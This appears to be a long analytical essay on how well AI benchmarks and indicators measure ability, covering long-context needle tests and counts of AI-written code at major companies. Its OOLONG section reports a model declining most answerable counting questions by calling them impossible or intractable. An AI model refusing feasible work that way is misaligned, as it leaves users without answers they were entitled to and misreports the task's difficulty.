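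OOLONG also shows how a needle-type indicator can mislead. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but much worse than the older GPT-5 on the message lists. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all the questions. When it declined, it usually called the task impossible or intractable.

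This can be read as a lack of ability or as caution. Someone who prefers no count to a wrong one might choose GPT-5.2, and Bertsch and colleagues think it would have scored higher if it had tried more often. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 45% of the questions because its reasoning exceeded the permitted length. At 512,000 tokens that share fell to 11.8%, for no known reason, and its score rose slightly even though the texts were twice as long. An OOLONG percentage therefore depends on a model's ability to work out totals, how often it tries, and the length limit.

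### Real documents and codebases

Some tests use real material instead of artificial needles. *One Thousand and One Pairs* uses pairs of nearly identical claims about a novel, written by its readers. A more recent test, QASPER-MP, puts eleven research papers into the context window. The question identifies the relevant paper only by an author's surname, as in "Smith et al.", or by a few words of its title. The model must work out which paper is meant, find the right paragraph and answer from it.

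Scores on such tests are further from the maximum, at least for small models. Before their extra training, the three models that Xu and colleagues used scored between 29% and 49% on AA-LCR. They scored between 34% and 49% on LongBench v2, a four-option multiple-choice test about long documents, where random guessing would give 25%.

More realistic tests are harder to interpret because a model can fail them in more ways. On SWE-Atlas-QnA, a model answers questions about a large codebase. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor because it more often left out key facts. It may have failed to find them, or found them but omitted them as unimportant. The second explanation is plausible, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models as needing fewer output tokens. Both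 failures are equally bad for a user who needs those facts, but only the first is a failure to handle long context.

### Do needle scores predict performance on other tasks?

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to validate these indicators. It tests 59 models on artificial recall tasks and on six kinds of task closer to real use: answering questions about books, summarising novels and legal cases, answering questions from many retrieved passages, writing answers with citations, ranking passages by relevance, and learning a new classification task from a long series of examples.

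For 35 of the models, Yen and colleagues checked whether the artificial tasks put the models in the same order as the realistic ones at 128,000 tokens. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

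The plain needle test's correlation with the realistic tasks was never above 0.8. The correlation for RULER's average score was always below 0.85, and no artificial task had an average correlation above 0.8. RULER's tasks with distracting needles were better predictors than the plain version. The best predictor was answering questions from retrieved passages. Scores on one such dataset, HotpotQA, had an almost linear relation to scores on questions about novels.

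With 35 models, a correlation of 0.8 means that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about six places, compared with about 14 if the rankings were unrelated. That is too imprecise for choosing between two similar models, but still useful for telling strong models from weak ones. Cronbach and Meehl took correlations of around 0.5 seriously as evidence about anxiety. But as with the general factor, mixing weak and strong models raises the correlations, so the needle test would probably predict much less among a few leading models.

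Yen and colleagues found that most models scored either close to 100% or close to zero on the plain needle test. Such scores cannot rank the models within either group. Five models at 128,000 tokens show how much they can hide:

| Model | Plain needle test | Harder recall tasks | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 90.7 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
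| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 90.0 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 95.2 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 36.2 | 91.0 | 59.7 | 43.6 |

Of the four models with perfect needle scores, one writes usable cited answers and the other three barely can. The fifth model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, failed most of the needle tests but ranked passages better than the other four.

Part of the shortfall lies in the realistic tasks themselves. Writing with citations and learning from examples correlated poorly with the other categories, and no proxy can closely follow two outcomes that diverge from each other. If two outcomes correlate at r, the highest correlation that one measure can have with both is

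√((1 + r) / 2)

For r = 0.3, that is about 0.81. A long-context rating is therefore better seen as a list of components than as a list of symptoms, and a reader should look at the component a job requires. This counts against both pooling everything into one long-context number and treating any single realistic task as the true measure.

The realistic tasks that HELMET uses as its outside criterion are still tests, and GPT-4o marked the answers for some of them. Its judgments on novel summaries agreed well with people's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.76 for completeness). But nobody checked whether needle scores predict which summaries a law firm would accept. The results also describe the models of 2024. Current models would need new correlations, because the leading ones now score close to 100% on a wider range of artificial tasks.

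### Finding a fact and using it

A model may find the right sentence and still answer badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval and problem solving separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of a text, filler in the middle and the question at the end. In one run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and they counted the recitation as correct only if every token matched. In another, it had to solve the problem.

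With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 academic questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy fell even when the added input contained nothing distracting. In one example, the model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and correctly concluded that x3 is 146. After the researchers inserted 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it repeated that x2 equals 100 but then wrote that the value of x2 was unknown. Accuracy also fell when they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that the only remaining difference from a short input was the distance between the evidence and the question.

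The larger commercial models of the time were much less affected, though the effect varied. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on a simple addition task, while Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the academic questions and scored about 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to choose an option. The experiment is good evidence that models don't always use the facts they can find, but it doesn't show that today's leading models still have this weakness to the same degree.

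Du and colleagues used this finding to design a remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy, which turns a long-context task into a short-context one. On RULER, this raised GPT-4o's already high scores by up to 4%.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, extended Kamradt's grid to test inference as well as retrieval. They added invented facts about fictional characters to Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so a model could not answer from memory. Some questions were about the stated facts, and others required the model to draw conclusions from them. The table gives accuracy with each model's context window full, averaged over ten depths. The last column shows the results when the instructions also told the model to say so if the text did not contain the answer.

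| Model | Window (tokens) | Stated facts | Inferences | Stated facts, told not to invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 88% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 48% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 92% | 97% |

Accuracy at finding information went with accuracy at inference for Gemini and GPT-5 mini, but not for Claude Haiku. Context window size did not predict accuracy, since the model with the smallest window did almost as well as the one with the largest. Adding one instruction lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 17 points, as much as many differences between rival models. Businesses often give such instructions to prevent invented answers, so a needle score from a prompt without one may overstate the accuracy their customers will get.

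Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text in nine different patterns. GPT-5 mini found all ten when the facts lay mostly near the beginning and end, but none when they clustered in the middle. The paper gives a probability of about 1 in 93,000 that chance would produce such a difference. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but they came from a single quiz on each pattern, so one refusal could have made all ten wrong. The result justifies testing scattered facts more often, but many more quizzes are needed to support the paper's claim of a structural weakness.

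A model can also answer correctly without finding the right evidence. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked models to give the line numbers their answers depended on. In one text, line 1,284 mentions that a character called Stuart is a long-standing vegan, and the model has to say who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. On an ordinary test, the answer "Stuart" earns full marks even if the model guessed, but here the model must also cite line 1,284.

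Banerjee and colleagues tested ten commercial and three open-weight models on texts of up to a million characters. When an answer depended on two sentences, models often cited only part of the evidence. When the text contradicted what a model had learned in training, the gap widened between how often it answered correctly and how often it also cited the correct evidence. This matters to a user who trusts a model to check a contract against common practice, because the unusual clause is the important one. Requiring citations also gives the user a line to check.

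The title's claim that reading is not the bottleneck is based on tests that made reading easier than searching. In the experiment with news articles, the models that read directly received every article they needed plus 20 others, for an average input of about 63,000 tokens. The search system had to choose from all 609 articles, and it found one relevant passage far more reliably than it found all of them. These results are strong evidence that search handles questions that need several facts poorly, but weak evidence that models read well near the end of a million-token window.

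### Keeping track during long work

In all these tests the model receives the whole text at once. An agent that works for hours produces its own text, which eventually fills the context window. The surrounding software must then select what to keep. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, used to have models summarise their work at this point, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

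How the software carries work forward can matter more than the size of the context window, and is one reason ARC-AGI-3 scores depend so much on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. A needle score would not have predicted that difference. Remembering a user from one month to the next is a separate ability that a long window does not provide.

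### Which tests still separate the leading models?

Models have nearly saturated the eight-needle version of MRCR in less than a year, as they did the plain needle test before it. On texts of between 512,000 and about a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so the test can't measure any further improvement at those lengths. Simon Willison, an independent commentator on AI, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting challenges in this area. That seems right for keeping similar passages apart, but, as the example of GPT-5.2 showed, a high MRCR score doesn't establish that Astra is equally good at totalling.

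OpenAI's table gives no MRCR scores for Anthropic's or Google's models, so it cannot show whether different developers' models still score differently on the test. Artificial Analysis compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on science, factual knowledge and other subjects, but its headline results include no needle test. These figures do not show which of the three models is best with long texts. A high rank in a general index does not show this either, because long-context tasks can differ greatly from one another.

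In the results above, GraphWalks could still separate models on texts above 128,000 tokens, with 35 points between first and third place. OOLONG could too, with most models scoring below 50%. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. MRCR scores rose quickly, so a tester who wants a lasting measure should favour tasks in which most of the text matters and the difficulty can increase with the text's length.

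### What a pass or a failure supports

The needle test is useful mainly because finding a fact is necessary for most other uses of a long text. A model that cannot find a plainly worded sentence in 500,000 tokens is unlikely to notice a subtle one there, so a tester can skip harder tests when a model fails this one. The grid also shows where failures occur. A user who sees that a model loses facts in the middle of a full window can split long documents into parts. Testers can also invent new facts every time, which makes leaked answers much less of a problem than on a fixed set of questions. Yen and colleagues keep the harder recall tasks for such reasons, as a quick check during development.

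Gemini-1.5-Pro shows the limit of this defence. It found only 36.2% of the plain needles but scored 91.0% on harder recall tasks of the same length, so an inability to find facts cannot be the whole explanation. Before concluding that a model lacks the ability, a tester should read some of the failed answers, in case it refused, ran out of space or used the wrong format. With that check made, the tests support different inferences:

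| Test | A high score is good evidence that a model can | It leaves open whether the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Needle test | Find a plainly worded, out-of-place fact at that length | Find a fact in different words, or use it |
| RULER | Pick the right fact out of similar ones and follow explicit chains | Manage without shared keywords |
| NoLiMa | Recognise a relevant fact by its meaning | Find every relevant fact |
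| MRCR | Keep near-identical passages apart and in order | Draw conclusions from them |
| GraphWalks | Follow explicit links across a long list | Notice links that ordinary prose only implies |
| OOLONG | Judge and total many small items | Weigh evidence that cannot simply be counted |
| Tests on documents and codebases | Answer similar questions about similar material | Carry out the larger job that raises the questions |

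These inferences hold only for the lengths, filler and instructions the tester used. A law firm that wants to locate clauses could start with RULER and NoLiMa results at the length of its own files. A company that wants to count complaints would learn more from OOLONG, and even more from having the model count a batch its staff have already counted by hand.

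## Code written by AI: does a count of output measure ability?

Counts of AI-written code come from real work, whereas long-context scores come from tests. The usual indicator is the AI code share, the fraction of an organisation's new code that it credits to AI. Many readers take a high share to mean that AI can do most of a programmer's job, or that AI companies are developing their products much faster than before. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see the use of AI inside the leading companies as a sign that AI research will soon be fully automated, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the tools programmers have always used.

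### What the companies counted

Google's figures go back furthest, and they show how much depends on the unit. In June 2024 its engineers published a share based on characters:

share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters)

Characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions made up 50% of all the characters they accepted or typed. This share excluded pasted text, so someone who accepted 1,000 characters, typed 1,000 and pasted 2,000 would have had a share of 50%, although the suggestions supplied only a quarter of the text. The formula also doesn't subtract suggestions that a programmer accepts and then rewrites.

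Four months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI's share had presumably not halved over the summer, so the two figures must have measured different things. Pichai's figure rose to well over 30% in April 2025, about 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Particle News' *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* points out that Google has not defined the 75%. It could be the share of lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes (those added to the official version of a program).

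Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that software had written "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories. Taken literally, this describes all of Microsoft's code, old and new. But if a repository of 10 million lines gains 1 million in a year, AI would account for only about 9% of the total even if it wrote every new line. Nadella may have meant new code, or code in certain projects.

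Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this had come true inside Anthropic. Yet in January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide share at between 70% and 90%. The share may have fallen, but more likely the earlier figure covered only some teams or some kinds of code. METR (2026) cites a later Anthropic figure for volume, an eightfold increase in merged lines attributed to the company's Mythos model.

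OpenAI's accounts have mostly concerned individuals and teams. gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026) relays a post by co-founder Greg Brockman, who had heard from several top engineers that since December Codex had gone from writing small tests to writing essentially all their code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand, in what the team estimates was a tenth of the usual time. The team had forbidden itself to write code, so the AI's 100% share is weaker evidence of ability than the fact that the product worked well enough for people inside OpenAI to use it every day.

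| Company | Date | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2024 | 50% | Characters accepted from AI, out of all characters accepted or typed |
| Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that engineers accepted, in an unstated unit |
| Google | April 2026 | About 75% | New code that engineers approved, in an unstated unit |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in repositories, as a rough estimate |
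| Anthropic | October 2025 | 90% | Code at the company, in an unstated unit |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the whole company, in an unstated unit |
| Anthropic | By July 2026 | 8 times as much | Merged lines |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Essentially all | Several engineers' descriptions of their own work |

These figures cannot be used to rank the four companies, let alone their models. None of them is a count of the changes that AI started without a request from a person. Such a count would come closer to measuring independent work.

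### The arithmetic of a share

An invented company shows what even a well-defined share leaves out. Its staff write 100,000 lines a month, and they continue to do so after AI arrives and adds 900,000 lines of its own. The AI code share is then

900,000 / (100,000 + 900,000) = 90%

AI's share of the code is the same whether the added lines run a profitable new product or are duplicates and single-use scripts. AI also hasn't taken over 90% of the old work, since people still write as much code as before. If the company then deletes 600,000 useless AI-written lines, its software improves, but AI's share falls to 75%.

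A code share and a rise in volume can also be nearly the same information. If people keep writing the same amount by hand and total output becomes k times as large, then

share = 1 − 1/k

If people kept writing the same amount of code and AI wrote the rest, an eightfold rise in output would make AI's share 87.5%. Anthropic's eightfold increase and its AI-written share of 70% to 90% therefore shouldn't count as two independent signs of progress.

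A high share also changes little even when output changes a lot. To raise the invented company's share from 90% to 95%, AI would have to write 1.9 million lines a month instead of 900,000. The share would also reach 95% if people wrote about half as much by hand while AI output stayed the same. Like a saturated benchmark, a share above 90% leaves little room to show improvement.

### Lines of code before AI

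Programmers distrusted line counts long before AI could write code. In early 1982, the managers of Apple's Lisa computer project asked their engineers to report each week how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it about six times as fast and roughly 2,000 lines shorter. He entered −2,000 on the form, and the managers soon stopped asking him to fill it in.

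The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1988 that people who count lines of code should think of them as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced". A person may later have to understand, test and repair each line, so a shorter program that does the same job is usually better. The same task may also take five lines in one programming language and fifty in another, but choosing the second language does not make a programmer ten times as productive.

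Compilers translate programmers' code into machine instructions, and for decades they have generated almost all of the instructions that computers run. A "compiler code share" would have been close to 100% for most of that time, but it would not have shown that compilers could design software. AI models plainly do more of the programmer's thinking than compilers do, but the AI code share only counts the text they produce, so it doesn't measure how much more.

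When people had to type code themselves, the number of lines was at least loosely tied to effort. Very few programmers would write 20,000 unnecessary lines, because it would take them weeks. A model can cheaply produce that many in an afternoon, so we can't assume that any link between volume and useful work in human programmers also holds for AI.

### When staff are judged on their use of AI

Several companies have made AI use a target for their staff. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that using AI was now a baseline expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. In June, Julia Liuson, head of Microsoft's developer division, told managers that AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider employees' use of it when assessing them. In August, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had dismissed engineers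 who had not started using AI coding tools and had no good reason.

Coinbase also set a target for the indicator. In September 2025 Armstrong announced that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than 50% by October. He added that people must review and understand the code, and that some parts of the business could not use it. But the target still gave Coinbase programmers a reason to choose a longer fix by AI over a two-line fix by hand. If the share passed 50%, an outsider could not tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the target.

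Meta told its staff in late 2025 that, starting in 2026, their reviews would consider what they achieved with AI. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that an internal Meta leaderboard ranked employees by the number of tokens they used. Tokens are an even poorer measure of useful work than lines of code, because an employee can move up the leaderboard by leaving agents running overnight on tasks nobody needs.

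Goodhart's law applies here too, but the pressure acts on the people who use the model rather than on its developers. A sudden rise in the share of a company's code written by AI would be better evidence of ability if it followed the release of a new model rather than a new rule for staff. In practice, both often happen within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Why faster coding need not mean much faster work

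Suppose that AI really does make coding much faster. The effect on the whole job depends on how much of it is coding. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a fraction p of a job and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In another invented example, coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes ten times as fast. The whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only 1.67 times as fast, because meetings, planning, review and waiting for results would still take 60% of the original time.

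The gain is smaller if the code written faster needs more checking. Suppose review made up 10% of the same job and now takes twice as long. The job then takes 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.74 of the original time, and the speed-up falls to about 1.35 times.

The same arithmetic helps to interpret the eightfold rise at Anthropic. The hypothetical engineer can finish at most 1.67 times as many pieces of work as before, so if their merged lines rise eightfold, either each piece contains nearly five times as much code on average or the engineer has switched to work that involves more code. Neither change is necessarily bad. In an internal study Anthropic published in December 2025, staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise. This included minor repairs and nice-to-have tools. Such work adds many lines, but much of it was presumably worth less than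 the work people already thought worth doing by hand.

Evidence from other businesses also suggests that producing more code does not necessarily mean finishing more software. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, in which AI agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies human review as the next bottleneck. If so, the code could still be good, since good code also has to wait for a reviewer. But anyone who predicted these firms' product releases from the volume of code would have been wrong.

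### What happened in randomised trials

The time people take to finish a task is a better measure of how useful AI is. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

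Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The developers' mistaken estimates matter as much as the slowdown. The share of code written by AI depends on programmers choosing to use AI and accepting what it writes. These developers did both and were convinced that AI had helped, although it had slowed them down. So at least in early 2025, programmers' willingness to use AI code was not good evidence that it made their work faster.

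Sixteen developers are a small sample, and AI may have less to contribute when developers know a project very well. Results were better in three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, where access to an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. But the researchers counted merged changes to measure completed tasks, so their outcome was itself a count of output.

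METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time (95% interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown.

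METR considered the results unreliable because the people and tasks were no longer representative. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If people hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial underestimates AI's benefit. Mogensen and Stockton treat the newer result as a change of direction, but they likewise have limited confidence in it.

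Developers who turn down paid work because they would have to do without an AI tool evidently value it. They might still overestimate how much time it saves, as the first group did, or they might value it because it makes work less tiring. Asking them cannot settle how much time it saves, and randomised trials become harder to run as AI becomes more popular.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

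Speed is of little use if the code is poor. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

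Reviewers differ in how strict they are, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore expressed every model's result as a percentage of the human one:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance of AI changes / acceptance of human changes

To allow for the reviewers' strictness, the share of a model's changes that maintainers would have merged was divided by 68%, so a share of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' scores with the maintainers were 35 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

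Some of the rejected code did not solve the problem or broke another part of the program. Other rejected code worked but was wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. The first kind of failure means that the test missed a fault, while the second might disappear with clearer instructions. METR makes this point itself and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again.

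The maintainers also had no access to the usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have made the human standard too high. On the other hand, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which were common in the AI changes. None of this is likely to explain the 24-point gap. METR's estimate that the gap was widening by almost 10 points a year is much less certain. The estimate drops to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when it includes only the models that were the best of their time.

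The changes in this study were small, with human versions averaging about 17 lines. Larger changes fared worse in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of those tasks, but METR's reviewers considered none of its solutions ready to merge. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the pass rates of today's models. But they do show that counts of generated code, code that passes tests and merged code can differ greatly.

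Merged code can still cause trouble later. GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, examined 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. Between 2021 and 2024, copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3% of changed lines, while moved lines, which often mean programmers were tidying up or reusing old code, fell from 25% to under 10%. New lines also became more likely to need revision within two weeks. These changes coincided with the spread of AI assistants, but GitClear did not know which lines AI had written, and other habits may have changed in the same years.

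*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor, but the difference was gone after two months. Warnings from software that checks for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and both increases lasted. Projects may have adopted Cursor just as they were starting a burst of work, which would exaggerate the first month's gain. Still, measuring Cursor's benefit by the lines added that month would have greatly overestimated it.

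### What AI companies report about themselves

If a high share of AI-written code meant much faster progress, the effect should be easiest to see at the companies that build AI. Google DeepMind looked for it, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The report also found that some components of the research are becoming automatic while humans remain involved.

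Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

These findings are consistent. AI can write most of the code while people direct nearly all of the changes, because writing a change and deciding what it should do are separate activities. DeepMind did not find a large acceleration, though a reader who knew only that AI wrote most of the code could easily have expected one.

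Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been thinking of particular steps in the process, while the October report covers the whole process. AI could also have made a major contribution without speeding up progress, by keeping it steady as the remaining problems became harder. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a report that describes its measures, especially when the speaker has products to promote.

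OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, takes a position between these two. It says that AI tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that overall progress probably won't keep up with the figures for code and experiments. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure OpenAI's inputs. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had more computing power available too.

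The company concedes that the amount of code, though easy to count, is hard to interpret because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), still lists lines of code changed among the outputs of research, along with experiments and a capability index.

Anthropic's figures show a similar tension. In the December 2025 study, merged changes per engineer per day had risen by 67%, and the 132 staff who answered a survey estimated on average that AI made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half of them said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. For the later Mythos Preview, METR compares the eightfold rise in merged lines with another survey, in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Eighteen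 people are too few for a precise estimate, and METR finds such answers hard to turn into a measure of acceleration, but the respondents were at least addressing the question readers usually have in mind when they see the share of code written by AI.

### What a rising share does show

Defenders of the code share argue, with good reason, that if it rises a lot at a company that keeps its standards, engineers are probably finding the models' code usable for a growing range of work. Code has to run, and at companies such as Google an engineer has to approve it. A model from 2021 could not have written three-quarters of Google's new code, however hard managers pushed, because engineers would have spent all their time repairing it. Writing usable code is a real ability, and benchmark scores for coding rose over the same period.

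The argument is stronger for a trend than for a level, especially if the company always counts the same way. The share of Google's code written by AI rose from a quarter to three-quarters in 18 months, which is too large a rise for changes in wording to explain easily, even though Google hasn't defined the unit. It is much less clear that a company with a 90% share has better AI than one with 75%.

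Using the share of code written by AI to measure ability also assumes that reviewers stay as strict as they were. METR warns that the standards of open-source projects may change as agents write and review more code. A reviewer who has to read eight times as many lines may read each one less carefully. The share of AI code would then rise partly because reviewers missed more of its faults.

Some evidence from OpenAI is harder to explain by lower standards or pressure from managers. Several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received them instead. No manager had made low attendance a target. People seem to have stopped asking colleagues because the agents could help them, which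 supports the claim that the agents are useful for solving such problems.

### Better counts

A more informative measure would show how much work AI can do without people. Cotra's fraction of changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed comes closer to that. The invented company with a code share of 90% could score from 0% to about 90% on this measure, depending on who checks the code. DeepMind's figure gives a rough idea of the real difference. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but if 88% of changes needed a human to steer or contribute, only about 12% did not. Cotra's fraction could be higher than 12%, because a person may steer a change that AI then writes and reviews.

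The OpenAI team with no hand-written code is at the other extreme. By April 2026 it had merged about 1,500 changes and no longer had people review them, so it would score close to 100% on Cotra's measure. Its engineers spent their time finding where the agents failed and writing instructions and tests to prevent repeat failures. This shows that the arrangement is possible for one new internal product. An older system with millions of customers is a harder case, because a fault in it does more damage and nobody built it with agents in mind.

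Cotra's fraction has some of the weaknesses of the code share. An agent can split one change into ten, just as it can write ten lines where one would do. A company will also let AI handle small changes alone first, such as spelling corrections. Weighting each change by the time a skilled person would need to make it would reduce both problems, though someone would have to estimate those times.

OpenAI's November figures come close to measuring ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Long tasks remained harder than short ones, as we would expect if the figures reflect ability. Success also varied with the kind of work, from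 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, a difference that a single figure for the share of code written by AI would hide.

These rates are estimates too. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate will understate improvement if they assign harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks on which agents fail. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for these effects.

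Companies could address the problem of choice with the randomised trials that Cotra recommends. For example, a company might let AI alone review a random half of its low-risk changes and have people review the rest, then compare the faults found over the next three months. If the two halves did equally well, the company would have evidence that AI could review such changes, which a count of lines can't provide.

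## Do many weak indicators add up to one good list?

Needle scores and AI code shares are both weak indicators, but for unrelated reasons. Models can pass a needle test by matching words, while a code share can rise because managers demand it. A long list of weak indicators can still be reliable if their faults cancel out. Whether they do depends on how many of the indicators have the same fault.

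### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Let each indicator's score be the sum of three independent parts:

P = C + F + E

C is the model's capability and has variance 1. F is a fault that affects every indicator on the list in the same way, such as practice at multiple-choice questions, and has variance b. E is the indicator's own error, which has variance e and is unrelated to the other indicators' errors.

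Averaging k indicators keeps C and F but divides the variance of the separate errors by k. The average therefore correlates with capability at

r = 1 / √(1 + b + e/k)

Suppose that b is 0.5 and e is 1. One indicator then correlates with capability at 0.63 and the average of ten at 0.79. Adding more indicators never raises the correlation above 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. If the scores are normally distributed and we pick two models at random, the one with the higher score is more capable 72% of the time with one indicator, 79% with ten and at most 80% however many we use.

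A reader of the list can't observe C and F separately. What the reader can observe is how strongly the indicators agree, and any two of them correlate at

(1 + b) / (1 + b + e) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6

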